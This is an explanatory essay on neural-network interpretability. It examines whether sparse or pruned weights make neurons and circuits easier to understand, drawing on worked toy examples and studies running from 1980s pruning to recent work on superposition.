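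ARC's standard doesn't require an explanation that people can understand. ARC expects that a full explanation of a network could be as long as the network and just as unreadable, which is fine if an algorithm will use it. According to ARC, almost all other interpretability research aims for a partial understanding that people can follow. Finding out what a neuron responds to, or which neuron to change, doesn't require predicting the error rate to four digits.

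Some researchers are satisfied with a program that does the same task as the network. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that automatically turns a small recurrent network into Python code. It converts the hidden state into whole numbers and describes the network as a finite state machine, which is a list of states and rules for moving between them. The method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4 solved 30, but failed on 13 that the method solved. A correct program is useful, but by ARC's standard it would leave out why a network that is right 95.3% of the time fails on the rest.

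Formal proofs are more demanding. ARC discusses work by Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, who proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. Checking every input gives the best bound but a very long proof, while a bound of 0% needs almost no proof. Understanding the network helps you find a proof between these extremes. But a proof must allow for the worst case in every interaction it doesn't examine, and the bounds became looser as the proofs became shorter. ARC also estimated the same transformer's accuracy by assuming that unexamined interactions have no particular pattern. This estimate was much closer to the true accuracy, but it comes with no guarantee.

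### A transformer that adds on a clock face

The best-known network understood by a looser standard is a transformer that does modular addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. It has over 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as the network that ARC could not fully understand.

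Its algorithm is easier to follow with 12 numbers on a clock face, where each hour is 30 degrees. The number 10 is at 300 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 450 degrees, which points in the same direction as 90, or 3 o'clock, and 10 + 5 does leave 3 after you subtract 12. The network doesn't store angles, though. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, then combines them with the usual identities, where a and b are the two angles:

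- cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = 0.5 × (−0.87) − (−0.87) × 0.5 = 0
- sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = (−0.87) × (−0.87) + 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 1

A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean 90 degrees. The network then gives each possible answer a score, the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 are close behind at 0.87. A second clock on which each hour is 150 degrees separates them:

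| Possible answer | First clock | Second clock | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 9 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

Only the right answer gets the top score on both clocks. With 113 numbers, a neighbour of the right answer would score more than 0.998 on the first clock, so extra clocks help even more. The trained network used five, each with its own step size (frequency).

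Nanda and colleagues checked this account against both weights and activations. They found only a handful of frequencies in the weights that represent the input numbers. They could approximate the weights from the MLP neurons to the output with ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. Most MLP neurons followed a simple formula in a single frequency. In ablations, removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores made the network worse, while removing any other frequency did not.

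None of this relied on sparse connections, because nearly all the weights are nonzero. You see no pattern if you read the weights one at a time, but one appears when you rewrite them in a Fourier basis, which describes how they change from one input number to the next as a sum of waves. Almost all the waves have a size close to zero, and the five that remain are the clocks. So a network with dense weights can have a short description in other coordinates, and sparse connections are not necessary for understanding it.

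But someone has to find the right coordinates. For modular addition, waves are a natural guess because they repeat, as remainders do. There is no similarly natural guess for finding the second-largest of ten numbers, let alone for most of what a language model does. The argument for sparse weights is that they could let you read a network in the coordinates it already has.

### Disputes over the same small networks

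Even this example has competing interpretations. *The Clock and the Pizza* found a second common algorithm for modular addition, which takes the point halfway between the two numbers on the clock face, without multiplying cosines and sines. For 10 and 5, this midpoint is at 225 degrees. For 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, it is at 45 degrees. Both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre, on opposite sides, and each sum has its own line.

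The two algorithms can be told apart because they fail differently. If the two numbers are opposite each other on the clock face, like 10 and 4, their midpoint is the centre, so the Pizza algorithm has no line to read. It is less confident when the numbers are nearly opposite, while the Clock algorithm's confidence doesn't depend on how far apart they are. IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics, notes in its summary of the study that some networks used more complex procedures instead of either algorithm.

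McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that these are variants of a single, more abstract algorithm, which combines several approximate remainders to determine the answer. If they are right, earlier researchers disagreed partly about the level of detail. The Clock and the Pizza are still different computations, since they give different scores on nearly opposite numbers.

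A similar dispute arose over networks that combine shuffles. There are 120 ways to reorder five cards, and doing any two in a row gives another of the 120. Mathematicians call such a collection a group. The network receives two shuffles and must output the combined one. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the clock idea to this task. In its account, the network represents each shuffle by a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of each possible answer. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined such networks and gave a different account, in which neurons sort the shuffles into classes, such as all those that move the first card to third place, and the network combines information about the classes to find the answer.

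Both groups had evidence from trained networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both had missed and combined parts of the two accounts. They also used their description to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy, which is a stricter test of an explanation than ablation. For shuffles of five cards, the proof took about a third as long as checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. They could not prove any useful bound from the earlier explanations alone.

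## Why would fewer connections make a neuron easier to interpret?

Two separate arguments suggest that sparse connections make neurons easier to interpret. The first is that a person can follow only a short list of weights. The second is that training tends to keep each concept in one place when weights are scarce. Each argument needs its own evidence, because a network could become easier to read without its neurons becoming any less polysemantic.

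### A short list of weights

Suppose each input to a neuron is either on (1) or off (0). With three inputs there are eight cases, and you can check them all, but with a thousand inputs there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too many to check.

If a neuron has four inputs, each with a weight of 1, and a bias of −3, it outputs 1 when all four inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues found this pattern of four positive weights and a negative bias in networks they trained on logic formulas (*Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, 2025).

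Suppose the neuron has 996 more inputs, half with a weight of 0.05 and half with −0.05. Each has little effect alone, but if each is on half the time, independently of the others, their total typically differs from zero by about 0.8. When three of the original four inputs are on, the neuron should not fire. Its sum is now 0 plus that random total, so it fires about half the time. The small weights therefore can't be ignored or explained one by one. If they were all exactly zero, "fires when all four are on" would be a complete description.

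A long list of weights is still readable if it has a pattern, as the weights of the curve detectors do. For example, a neuron with a thousand weights of 0.001 computes the average of its inputs. So the argument for fewer connections applies to long lists of weights with no known pattern.

### Spreading a concept uses up weights

Suppose a transformer uses ten residual channels to record that the current token is inside a quotation, and five neurons use this information. The neurons need 50 weights if each reads all ten channels, but only five if the information is on a single channel. A dense network has the other 45 weights anyway, so there is no penalty for spreading the concept over ten channels. But if the number of nonzero weights is fixed, using those 45 elsewhere could lower the loss. This is essentially why Gao and colleagues expect sparse weights to discourage a model from distributing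 a concept over many channels or using more neurons for it than necessary.

Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that training does not push a network to confine a circuit to particular neurons unless researchers add an explicit penalty to the loss.

By this argument, limiting connections should reduce sharing but not eliminate it, since a neuron with three inputs can still respond to three unrelated things. The size of the reduction depends on how else the network could use the weights it saves.

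### Two concepts in one unit

The smallest example from Elhage and colleagues shows both the expected gain and its price. It has two concepts with strengths a and b, and one hidden unit that holds h = a − b. The unit has no ReLU of its own, so it can be negative. Two outputs try to recover the concepts, ReLU(h) for a and ReLU(−h) for b:

| a | b | h | Output for a | Output for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
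| 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The outputs reproduce either concept fully when it is present alone, but when both are fully present they cancel, and the outputs are the same as if neither were there.

Comparing average errors shows when this is better than storing a and dropping b. Suppose each concept is present with probability p, independently of the other, and that its strength when present is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The calculation uses squared error, as Elhage and colleagues do, and leaves out biases for simplicity. If the unit stores only a, the average error is p/3, because b is present with probability p and the average square of its strength is 1/3. If the unit stores both, errors occur only when both are present, which has probability p². Each output is then off by the smaller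 of the two strengths, whose average square is 1/6, so the total error for the two outputs averages p²/3. Storing both therefore multiplies the error by p. If each concept is present one time in ten, superposition removes 90% of the error.

The importance of each concept also matters. If errors in b count only a tenth as much as errors in a, dropping b gives a loss of p/30, while storing both gives a loss of about 0.18p². Superposition then gives the lower loss only if the concepts are present less than about 18% of the time.

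Elhage and colleagues varied the rarity and importance of concepts in trained networks, and their results agreed with formulas like these. Superposition appears only when concepts are rare enough, and the threshold depends on their relative importance. They call this abrupt switch a phase change. In a model with 20 concepts and about five hidden units, the less important concepts went into superposition first.

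They also gave the hidden units a ReLU. With ten concepts and five neurons, the neurons were monosemantic when concepts were common and polysemantic when concepts were rare, and some networks had both kinds. Another network learned to compute absolute values for more concepts than it had neurons, though a clean solution needs two neurons per concept. They consider it very unclear what carries over from these toy networks to real ones. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, have since proved some of the findings for similar toy models, and their results are tightest when concepts are very rare.

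Now allow the hidden unit only one nonzero input weight. It can hold h = a, which is easy to name, and a comes back exactly whether or not b is present. But b is lost. To get it back you need a second unit that holds b:

| Version | Hidden units | Nonzero weights | Possible weights | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both concepts in one unit | 1 | 4 | 4 | either concept, if alone |
| One input weight allowed | 1 | 2 | 4 | a only |
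| One unit for each concept | 2 | 4 | 8 | both, always |

The clean version in the last row has no more nonzero weights than the superposed one, but it needs another unit. If you limit the connections and keep the width fixed, the network becomes less capable.

### Why width matters

If a layer has more concepts than neurons, not every concept can have its own neuron. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) makes this point with the pigeonhole principle. Removing connections doesn't change this, so a sparse network has to be wide to store every concept in its own neuron. Elhage and colleagues suggest that ordinary networks noisily simulate much larger, sparser ones. If so, one could try to directly train a network closer to the larger one.

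A wider sparse network also has more ways to arrange its nonzero weights. Gao and colleagues note that specifying which weights are nonzero takes on the order of L0 log N bits, where L0 is the number of nonzero weights and N is the number of possible ones. In the toy example, four nonzero weights can be arranged in only one way among four positions, but in 70 ways among eight, so specifying one of those arrangements takes about 6 bits.

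In a larger example, two layers of 100 neurons have 10,000 possible connections between them. If 2,000 of the weights are nonzero, each neuron in the second layer has 20 inputs on average, and specifying which connections are present takes about 7,200 bits. With 1,000 neurons in each layer and the same 2,000 nonzero weights, there are a million possible connections. Each neuron in the second layer then has two inputs on average, and specifying the connections takes about 20,800 bits. The wider network can represent more functions with the same number of nonzero weights, and each of its neurons has fewer inputs to examine. Gao and colleagues report that widening a model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed improved both its capability and its interpretability by their measure.

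Kong and colleagues tested the effect of width separately, using a logic task. The network received 32 on-off inputs in eight groups of four and had to answer yes if all four inputs in at least one group were on. They trained a network with eight neurons, then split each neuron in two, divided its inputs between the halves, and pruned the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero weights as before. Then they trained both versions further. The original network reached 78.7% accuracy. The split network reached 99.4% when each group's inputs stayed together and 88.7% when the inputs were divided at random.

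A random split helps because it makes collisions rare. Two groups collide when all eight of their inputs reach the same neuron. If a neuron receives a random half of the inputs, this has a 1 in 256 chance of happening. The split doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to 1/128 of what it was. However, a neuron can detect a group only if it receives all four of the group's inputs, and the chance of that is 1 in 16. On average, only one of the 16 neurons receives all four inputs of a given group, whereas all eight neurons did before the split. This may be why the random split did worse than the careful one.

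Extra neurons alone do not explain the gain, because a control with the same number of neurons and nonzero weights but overlapping inputs generally did worse. The split networks also scored better on two measures of how much the groups interfere with each other, but nobody tried to name the neurons in image classifiers to see whether they had become easier to interpret. The gains shrank when the original network already had plenty of neurons for the task.

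Another experiment also suggests that width alone is not enough. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models on children's stories. Their main model has 8,192 MLP neurons per layer, of which at most eight can be active at a time, so its activations are sparse, but its weights are dense. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe it from the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict which of 20 other texts activate it. Guessing scores 0.5. Neurons in a narrow model without the limit scored 0.565, and making that model 32 times wider raised the score only to 0.667. Adding the limit of eight at the larger width raised it to 0.866. Something has to make the network use the extra neurons for separate concepts, and this result doesn't show whether sparse weights do that as well as sparse activations.

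Polysemanticity can also arise in networks with neurons to spare. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) attributes the cases that Lecomte and colleagues found in such networks to random initial weights, which leave some neurons slightly useful for two concepts at once. Training can then strengthen both uses. Adding neurons would not prevent this, but limiting the weights might, if the second use is then no longer worth the weights it needs.

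### Pruning may force neurons to share more

Sparse training usually starts with a wide network, whereas pruning removes capacity from a network of ordinary width. If further training then restores the accuracy lost to pruning, the remaining neurons may have to represent more concepts than before.

This effect can be strong when the neurons themselves are removed. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers of 8,192. Each dense neuron mainly combined about 150 of the sparse ones. One dense neuron mixed parts of the body, verbs after "they", the word "again" and expressions of time.

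But a network that loses capacity can also drop concepts, as the toy unit did when it lost a weight. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) found a similar effect with dropout, a training method that silences random neurons so that the network can't rely on any one of them. Dropout reduced the estimated number of concepts in the network by up to half, though you might have expected it to make them more entangled. The proposed explanation is that each concept needed backup copies, which left room for fewer concepts.

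Finding out which happens in pruning requires counting the concepts both in each neuron and in the whole network. If accuracy holds and the average neuron responds to more concepts after pruning, the objection is right. If neurons respond to fewer concepts and the network as a whole has kept all its concepts, the objection is wrong. If neurons respond to fewer only because the network has lost some concepts, the pruned network is simpler but no longer does everything the original did. Studies that apply network dissection to pruned image classifiers measure part of this.

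### The removed weights may have mattered little

Pruning usually removes the weights that seem to matter least. This simplifies the diagram of the network, but if those weights had almost no effect, each neuron still responds to the same inputs, and a polysemantic neuron stays polysemantic.

Removing some connections could still help a reader, even if no neuron changed. In the toy example, the path from b to the output for a has a strength of −1, even though b carries no information about a. The path exists only because a and b share a unit. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call such connections "interference weights" in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, and see them as a central obstacle to explaining a model in general instead of one example at a time. Some of them do harm, as this one does when both concepts are present, but they are meaningless as explanations.

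You can test the objection by pruning without further training and comparing each neuron's activations before and after. If they hardly change, any gain in readability comes only from the shorter list of connections. If a neuron stops responding to one of its concepts, the removed weights contributed to that response. The test requires removing the 996 small weights above together, because each seems to have little effect on its own. Pruning whole neurons often hurts performance substantially. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, performance fell quickly when neurons were pruned from a network that had not been trained with a penalty to prepare it.

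### Short lists can make long chains

Replacing a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs with neurons that have at most three inputs each takes about 500 neurons in seven layers, with roughly 1,500 connections instead of 1,000. Each small neuron is trivial to interpret, but you have to trace the sum through seven layers to learn what the original neuron computed in one step. If all the original weights are equal, the sparse version is clearly worse. A network with only four layers is too shallow for this, so it has to leave out some of the inputs.

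If each neuron has fewer inputs but a task needs as many connections in total, or more, sparsity has only moved the difficulty from individual neurons to the circuit they form. Checking for this requires counting all the connections the task needs and the layers they pass through. Gao and colleagues counted total connections and found that their sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with the same loss. This is evidence that sparsity does more than move the difficulty for simple tasks. A task that depends on hundreds of weak clues would be a harder test.

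### A neuron inherits the meanings of its inputs

InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. It would pass all three meanings on to any neuron that had it as its only input, so that second neuron would be polysemantic despite having only one input weight.

However, a neuron can be easy to interpret even when its inputs are ambiguous. If one input fires for cats or cars and the other for cats or dogs, a neuron with weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of −1 fires only for cats, at least when each picture contains only one animal or vehicle. So how easy a neuron with polysemantic inputs is to interpret depends on how it combines them.

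If having few inputs helps only when those inputs are themselves interpretable, then neurons with few, polysemantic inputs should be about as hard to name as densely connected neurons. Making one layer sparse would also do little good if the layers before it stayed dense. But if neurons with few inputs are easier to interpret even when those inputs are polysemantic, the number of connections matters in its own right.

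Sparsity throughout the network should reduce the problem, since there would be fewer polysemantic inputs, but it doesn't seem to remove it. Gao and colleagues make all the weight matrices sparse and still find concepts spread over several nodes that also have other functions, though much less than in dense models. They suggest two possible reasons. A little superposition among small groups of nodes may be the better solution, in which case widening the network would not remove it. Or their models, with widths in the thousands, may be too narrow, and widths in the millions would be enough.

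## What do small pruned networks look like when every connection is drawn?

By the late 1980s, researchers were pruning networks to understand them. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1989) trained a network, removed the unit that mattered least, trained again, and repeated. They defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Researchers now call this ablation, though Mozer and Smolensky estimated the difference using less computation.

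One of their examples shows why they did not simply judge importance by the size of the weights. A network had four inputs, and the first was enough to give the right answer every time. The second and third only tended to agree with it. After training, the weights from these three inputs averaged 3.15, 1.23 and 0.83. Removing the first input raised the error by 5.36, while removing the third raised it by only 0.06, even though the third's average weight was about a quarter of the first's.

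In another example, a network sorted drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound by seven features. A long car and a triangular load are enough to tell them apart, and so are an open car and white wheels. The trained network used nearly all seven features because six of them correlate with the answer. Trimming it to two inputs left one of these pairs in all 100 runs, while removing inputs at random would do so 9.5% of the time. The trimmed network follows a rule that fits in a sentence, but the original network did not follow it. Mozer and Smolensky accepted this kind of loss, writing that one may prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right.

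In the 1990s, other researchers turned pruned networks into written rules. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, looked for rules of the form "if at least M of these N conditions hold". In their example, a neuron has three incoming weights of about 6.1 and four of about 1.1, and each input is 0 or 1. Suppose the neuron fires when the sum exceeds 11. Two large weights are enough, since they add up to 12.2, but one large weight and all four small ones add up to only 10.5. The small weights therefore never change the result, and the rule is "at least two of these three inputs are 1". The 996 small weights in the previous section could not be dropped like this, because together they were large enough to matter.

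Towell and Shavlik tried the method on two tasks with DNA sequences. On the training examples, the rules gave the same answer as the network 99% of the time in one task and 93% in the other. But when the network was wrong, the rules matched its answer only 10% and 31% of the time, so they did not explain its mistakes. Towell and Shavlik also built the networks from known biological rules, which gave the method an advantage because many neurons had names before training began.

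Some neurons still have too many inputs after pruning. Setiono (1997), in *Extracting Rules from Neural Networks by Pruning and Hidden-Unit Splitting*, replaced each such neuron with a small network trained to reproduce its activations, pruned that network, and repeated the process until every neuron had few inputs. Each neuron then has fewer weights to read, but the chains of neurons from input to output are longer.

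### Magnitude pruning and lottery tickets

Magnitude pruning removes the weights closest to zero. It takes little compute because it requires no ablations, but its results depend on the arbitrary scale of each neuron. In the invented two-neuron network from the section on tiny networks, the weight from M to P is the smallest of the ten before rescaling, at 0.35, and the largest afterwards, at 1.4. Magnitude pruning would remove it first from one version and last from the other, even though both versions compute the same function.

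Lu, Setiono and Liu's *NeuroRule* uses a pruning criterion that avoids this problem. It multiplies each input weight by each outgoing weight of the neuron it leads to, and removes the input weight if even the largest product is small. Rescaling a ReLU neuron doesn't change these products.

The best-known version of magnitude pruning comes from Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018). You train a network, remove a fixed share of the weights still left, starting with the smallest, reset the rest to their values before training, and repeat. *One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) gives 20% per round as the typical share, which leaves about 11% of the weights after ten rounds and 2% after eighteen. The hypothesis is that a dense network with random weights contains a subnetwork, the winning ticket, that can match the full network's accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone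 from its original starting weights. According to *Iterative Magnitude Pruning as a Renormalisation Group* (2023), Frankle and Carbin's results suggest that tickets with less than 10–20% of the weights can do this.

Frankle and Carbin also tried pruning the smallest weights before training, which worked much worse. *One Loop, Two Gains* reports that in larger networks, it helps to reset the weights to their values from early in training instead of their starting values.

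The lottery ticket hypothesis is about which networks can learn, not whether anyone can understand them. Testing it involves resetting the remaining weights to their early values and retraining them, so a neuron in the final network may do a different job than it did in the dense network.

### A digit classifier with 539 weights

In 2020, three researchers used the lottery-ticket procedure to test whether a sparser network is easier to interpret. Their network classified 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU neurons each. Of its 26,432 weights, 25,088 connected the pixels to the first hidden layer, 1,024 connected the two hidden layers, and 320 connected the second hidden layer to the ten outputs. It correctly classified a little over 95% of test images.

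With only 539 weights left, 2% of the original number, the network still reached 90.5% accuracy, but it made about twice as many errors as before pruning. A graph of its whole computation, with a vertex for each input and each arithmetic operation, had 963 vertices and 1,173 edges. The researchers found it too dense to give much insight into how the network worked.

Most of the clutter came from the connections between the pixels and the first layer, so the researchers replaced them with an image for each first-layer neuron, showing positive weights in green and negative ones in red. Some of these images showed recognisable shapes, while others looked like random pixels. The researchers also drew a separate graph for each digit, which is easier to read but doesn't show what the digits share. The later layers were still hard to follow.

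An image of a neuron's weights is about as easy to look at with 784 coloured pixels as with ten, so the researchers stopped pruning the first layer and removed more weights from the other two. The new network kept 95% of its weights, nearly all of them in the first layer, and was right 93.5% of the time. Its diagrams were much simpler. It was less clear what each first-layer neuron detected, but easy to see how the later layers used its output.

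### What the diagrams revealed

In the second network, the score for the digit 2 is constant. One reader of the work gave its value as −2.39. The network picks the digit with the highest score, so it answers "2" whenever the other nine scores are all below −2.39. Nothing in the network detects a 2, although someone who looked only at which images it labels "2" would probably have expected to find a detector.

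The researchers also followed individual images through the first network. The main reason it does not classify an image of a 1 as a 0 is that one neuron detects pixels in the middle, where a 0 is empty. For an image of a 6, some evidence pointed to a 0, but the same neuron's evidence against a 0 outweighed it.

Another reader noticed that the network mostly works by ruling digits out. This reader labeled two first-layer neurons "not-a-0", two "not-a-9" and three "not-a-4". Because of ReLU, a "not-a-4" neuron can lower the score for 4 but can never raise it. The labels are approximate, since the "not-a-9" neurons also affect the scores for 0 and 4.

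Two neurons that rule out a 1 respond strongly to pixels at the very bottom of the image, even though a 1 is a tall digit. The reader's explanation is that the dataset shifts every digit so that its centre of mass is in the middle of the image. If a 1 is a vertical stroke of 20 pixels, its lowest pixel is 9.5 rows below the centre. Adding ten pixels to the top row makes a rough 7 and raises the centre of mass, so the lowest pixel is now 12.7 rows below it. Only the 7 reaches the bottom rows. The top of the 7 is also closer to the centre, 6.3 rows above it instead of 9.5, which fits with the network recognising a 7 partly by empty rows at the top.

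If this is right, the neurons measure how far a digit extends from its centre of mass and do not need to distinguish straight lines from curves. The reader expected that a network would need a very different strategy if the digits were centred differently. Training a second network on images centred by their outer edges would test this, but the reader did not report trying it.

### An agent that ignores an input

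The researchers also trained an agent to play CartPole, a simulation in which the player moves a cart to keep a pole upright. The pruned agent achieved the highest possible score even though no path of nonzero weights led from the cart's velocity to the output, so the agent could not use that input.

Because the pruned weights are exactly zero, the missing path proves that the velocity has no effect in any situation. In a dense network, you would have to estimate that effect by changing the velocity in many situations, and you could miss one where it matters. The agent may still have used the velocity before pruning.

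### Why counting weights is a poor measure

The approach failed on a convolutional network, which applies the same small grid of weights at every position in an image. The network had three convolutional layers with six channels each, followed by an ordinary layer. Pruning cut it from 29,742 weights to 187, and its accuracy was only 80%, but the graph for the digit 7 alone still had 1,659 vertices.

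This happens because each convolutional weight appears in the graph many times. A 3-by-3 grid fits into a 28-by-28 image at 676 positions, so a single weight in the first layer can be used in 676 multiplications. Pruning removes some weights but does not reduce how often the network reuses the rest.

| Network | Weights left | Accuracy | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, all layers pruned | 539 (2%) | 90.5% | 963 vertices, hard to follow |
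| Digits, first layer not pruned | about 95% | 93.5% | readable, one per digit |
| Digits, convolutional | 187 (0.6%) | 80% | 1,659 vertices for one digit |

The network with by far the most weights was the easiest of these three to read. The researchers concluded that the number of weights is probably not the best measure of interpretability, and that sparsity helps only if the method of interpretation depends on it. Sparsity helped in the later layers, where reading the network meant following individual connections, but it wasn't necessary for looking at an image of weights.

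The convolutional result partly reflects the choice of diagram. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 are also convolutional, and researchers read them from one small grid of weights per connection without drawing every position. The 187 weights might be manageable if drawn that way. But images of weights work only when the inputs have a natural layout, as pixels do.

The evidence here is also informal. The researchers judged for themselves which diagrams were readable, and they did not name the dense network's neurons for comparison. The dense network may already have had "not-a-4" neurons, in which case pruning only made them easier to find. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) examines neurons more systematically in large pruned image models.

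One commenter objected that someone who wants a readable classifier could just train a decision tree, a chain of simple yes-or-no questions. Towell and Shavlik had compared the rules from their network with those from a program that learns decision trees. The network's rules were significantly more accurate on one of their DNA tasks, and there was no significant difference on the other. So training a neural network first is sometimes worthwhile, though theirs also started with the biological rules, which the tree program didn't have.

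### Recurrent networks pruned to a few neurons

In *Growing Sparse Computational Graphs with RNNs*, Primozic produced much smaller graphs by encouraging sparsity during training and pruning afterwards. He calls the results Bonsai networks, which are recurrent networks that solve small logic problems and represent true as 1 and false as −1.

The usual way to encourage sparsity is to add a penalty to the loss proportional to the size of each weight. A weight of 1.5 is then penalized 7.5 times as much as a weight of 0.2. Primozic's neurons needed fairly large weights to act as logic gates, so he used a penalty that rises steeply around 0.1 and is almost flat after that. With the default settings in his code, and before averaging over all the weights, the penalty is 0.2015 for a weight of 1.5, 0.2002 for 0.2, and about 0.00006 for 0.05. Bringing a weight close to zero therefore reduced the penalty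 substantially, but partly shrinking a large weight that the network needed barely changed it.

At first, the graphs were too messy to interpret, although the networks solved their tasks perfectly. Primozic stopped training once the error reached zero, usually after 5 to 15 minutes. One day he left a run going while he was out for a few hours. The penalty stayed level for thousands of batches and then suddenly fell, with almost no change in the error. The network had become much sparser long after it had learned the task.

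After training, he removed all weights below a cutoff, using the highest cutoff at which the network still gave correct answers on tens of thousands of random tests. He then rounded the remaining weights and deleted every neuron with no path to the output. Most networks lost over 90% of their weights.

One network had to output −1, −1, 1 over and over. Primozic expected it to store the three values and pass them around in a circle. It used only two stored values instead. At each step, it outputs the second value. The first value then becomes 1 if the two were equal and −1 if they differed, and the second becomes the opposite of the old first value:

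| Step | First value | Second value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Step 4 is the same as step 1, so the sequence repeats forever. The table is a complete explanation, but the task is about as easy as possible, since there is no input and only three situations occur.

The activation function, as well as sparsity, kept the graph small. Primozic designed it so that a single neuron can test whether two values are equal, which no single ReLU neuron can do. A ReLU version would need more neurons and connections for the same logic.

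Networks trained on larger tasks were harder to interpret. One that checked whether brackets were balanced kept count by changing a stored value by 0.04 for each bracket. Another of its values switched back and forth at every step, and Primozic was not entirely sure why the network needed it. A second network had to apply one of four logic gates to two inputs and move to the next gate on a signal. He could explain the part that tracks the current gate, but not the part that applies it, where two neurons have six inputs each. Six true-or-false inputs allow 64 combinations, and these neurons also feed into others. When he tried to train a network to imitate a miniature processor, it never learned the task.

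### Penalising long connections

A graph with few connections can still be hard to read if they cross in all directions. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, addressed this with brain-inspired modular training. They give every neuron a position on a plane and penalize each connection by its length times the size of its weight. A weight of 0.5 on a connection of length 4 gets the same penalty as a weight of 2 on a connection of length 1. The procedure also occasionally swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens their connections, which changes the drawing but not the function the network computes.

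They tried this on modular addition, the task with the clock-face algorithm, using 59 numbers instead of 113. The trained network was right every time. In the diagram, its connections formed a tree with three branches. Two branches represented the numbers as points on a circle, and the third represented them as a three-dimensional bow tie. In earlier networks, researchers had to transform the weights or activations before they could see any circles. Here each circle was aligned with the network's own units, probably because the penalty also applied to the values that represent each input. This supports the idea that sparse weights can let people read a network in its existing coordinates.

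Removing one of the three branches cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, depending on the branch. Liu and colleagues compare this to majority voting. The comparison is loose, because if each branch usually gave the right answer, the other two could still produce it without the third. The result seems closer to the clock-face algorithm, which adds the scores from several clocks.

The diagrams also look sparser than the networks are. Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line whose thickness depends on the weight's size, and most of the lines are too thin to see. A person reading the tree therefore ignores many small weights without checking their combined effect.

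Different random starting weights produced trees with different branching patterns, usually with an odd number of branches. Even adding noise with a typical size of one-millionth to the starting weights noticeably changed the connections near the output, though the overall tree shape remained.

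## Does pruning a trained network make its neurons easier to interpret?

Pruning made some small networks easier to draw, but the researchers did not check whether it also made individual neurons easier to interpret. Most studies that measured this in larger networks found little or no improvement. The most thorough one found that pruning made the weights better organised but did not make the neurons or circuits simpler.

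### Counting neurons that match a concept

Frankle and Bau (2019) ran an early test in *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*. They used the lottery-ticket procedure to prune ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. After each round of pruning, they reset the surviving weights to their values from early in training. They removed only weights, so every pruned network had as many neurons as the original.

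They measured interpretability with network dissection, the overlap score for labelled image regions, using labels for colours, textures, objects and scenes. A "neuron" here is a channel, which has an activation at every position in the image, and it counts as firing wherever that activation is among its highest 0.5% across the dataset. A neuron counts as interpretable if its overlap with some concept is more than 0.05 of the area the two cover together. This is a lenient threshold, since a neuron that fires on 100 pixels passes if it shares only 10 of them with a concept that also covers 100 (10/190 is about 0.053).

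Frankle and Bau applied this to 2,048 neurons in the last group of layers, in three networks with different random starts. The number of interpretable neurons and the number of different concepts they matched stayed about the same until only 16.8% of the weights were left. Both then declined gradually, starting at about the point where accuracy began to fall. Objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

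So pruning did not make the network lose concepts that dissection can detect, as long as accuracy held. But dissection only tests whether a neuron matches a concept, not what else the neuron responds to. A neuron that fires for both cats and cars could count as a cat detector before and after pruning, even if pruning removed its response to cars.

Some individual neurons changed even though the totals stayed stable. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of the originally interpretable neurons were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still matched the same concept. This means only a little over half had kept their concept. Frankle and Bau point out that their procedure retrains the network almost from the beginning, so neurons can learn something new, and that a shorter retraining might have a different effect.

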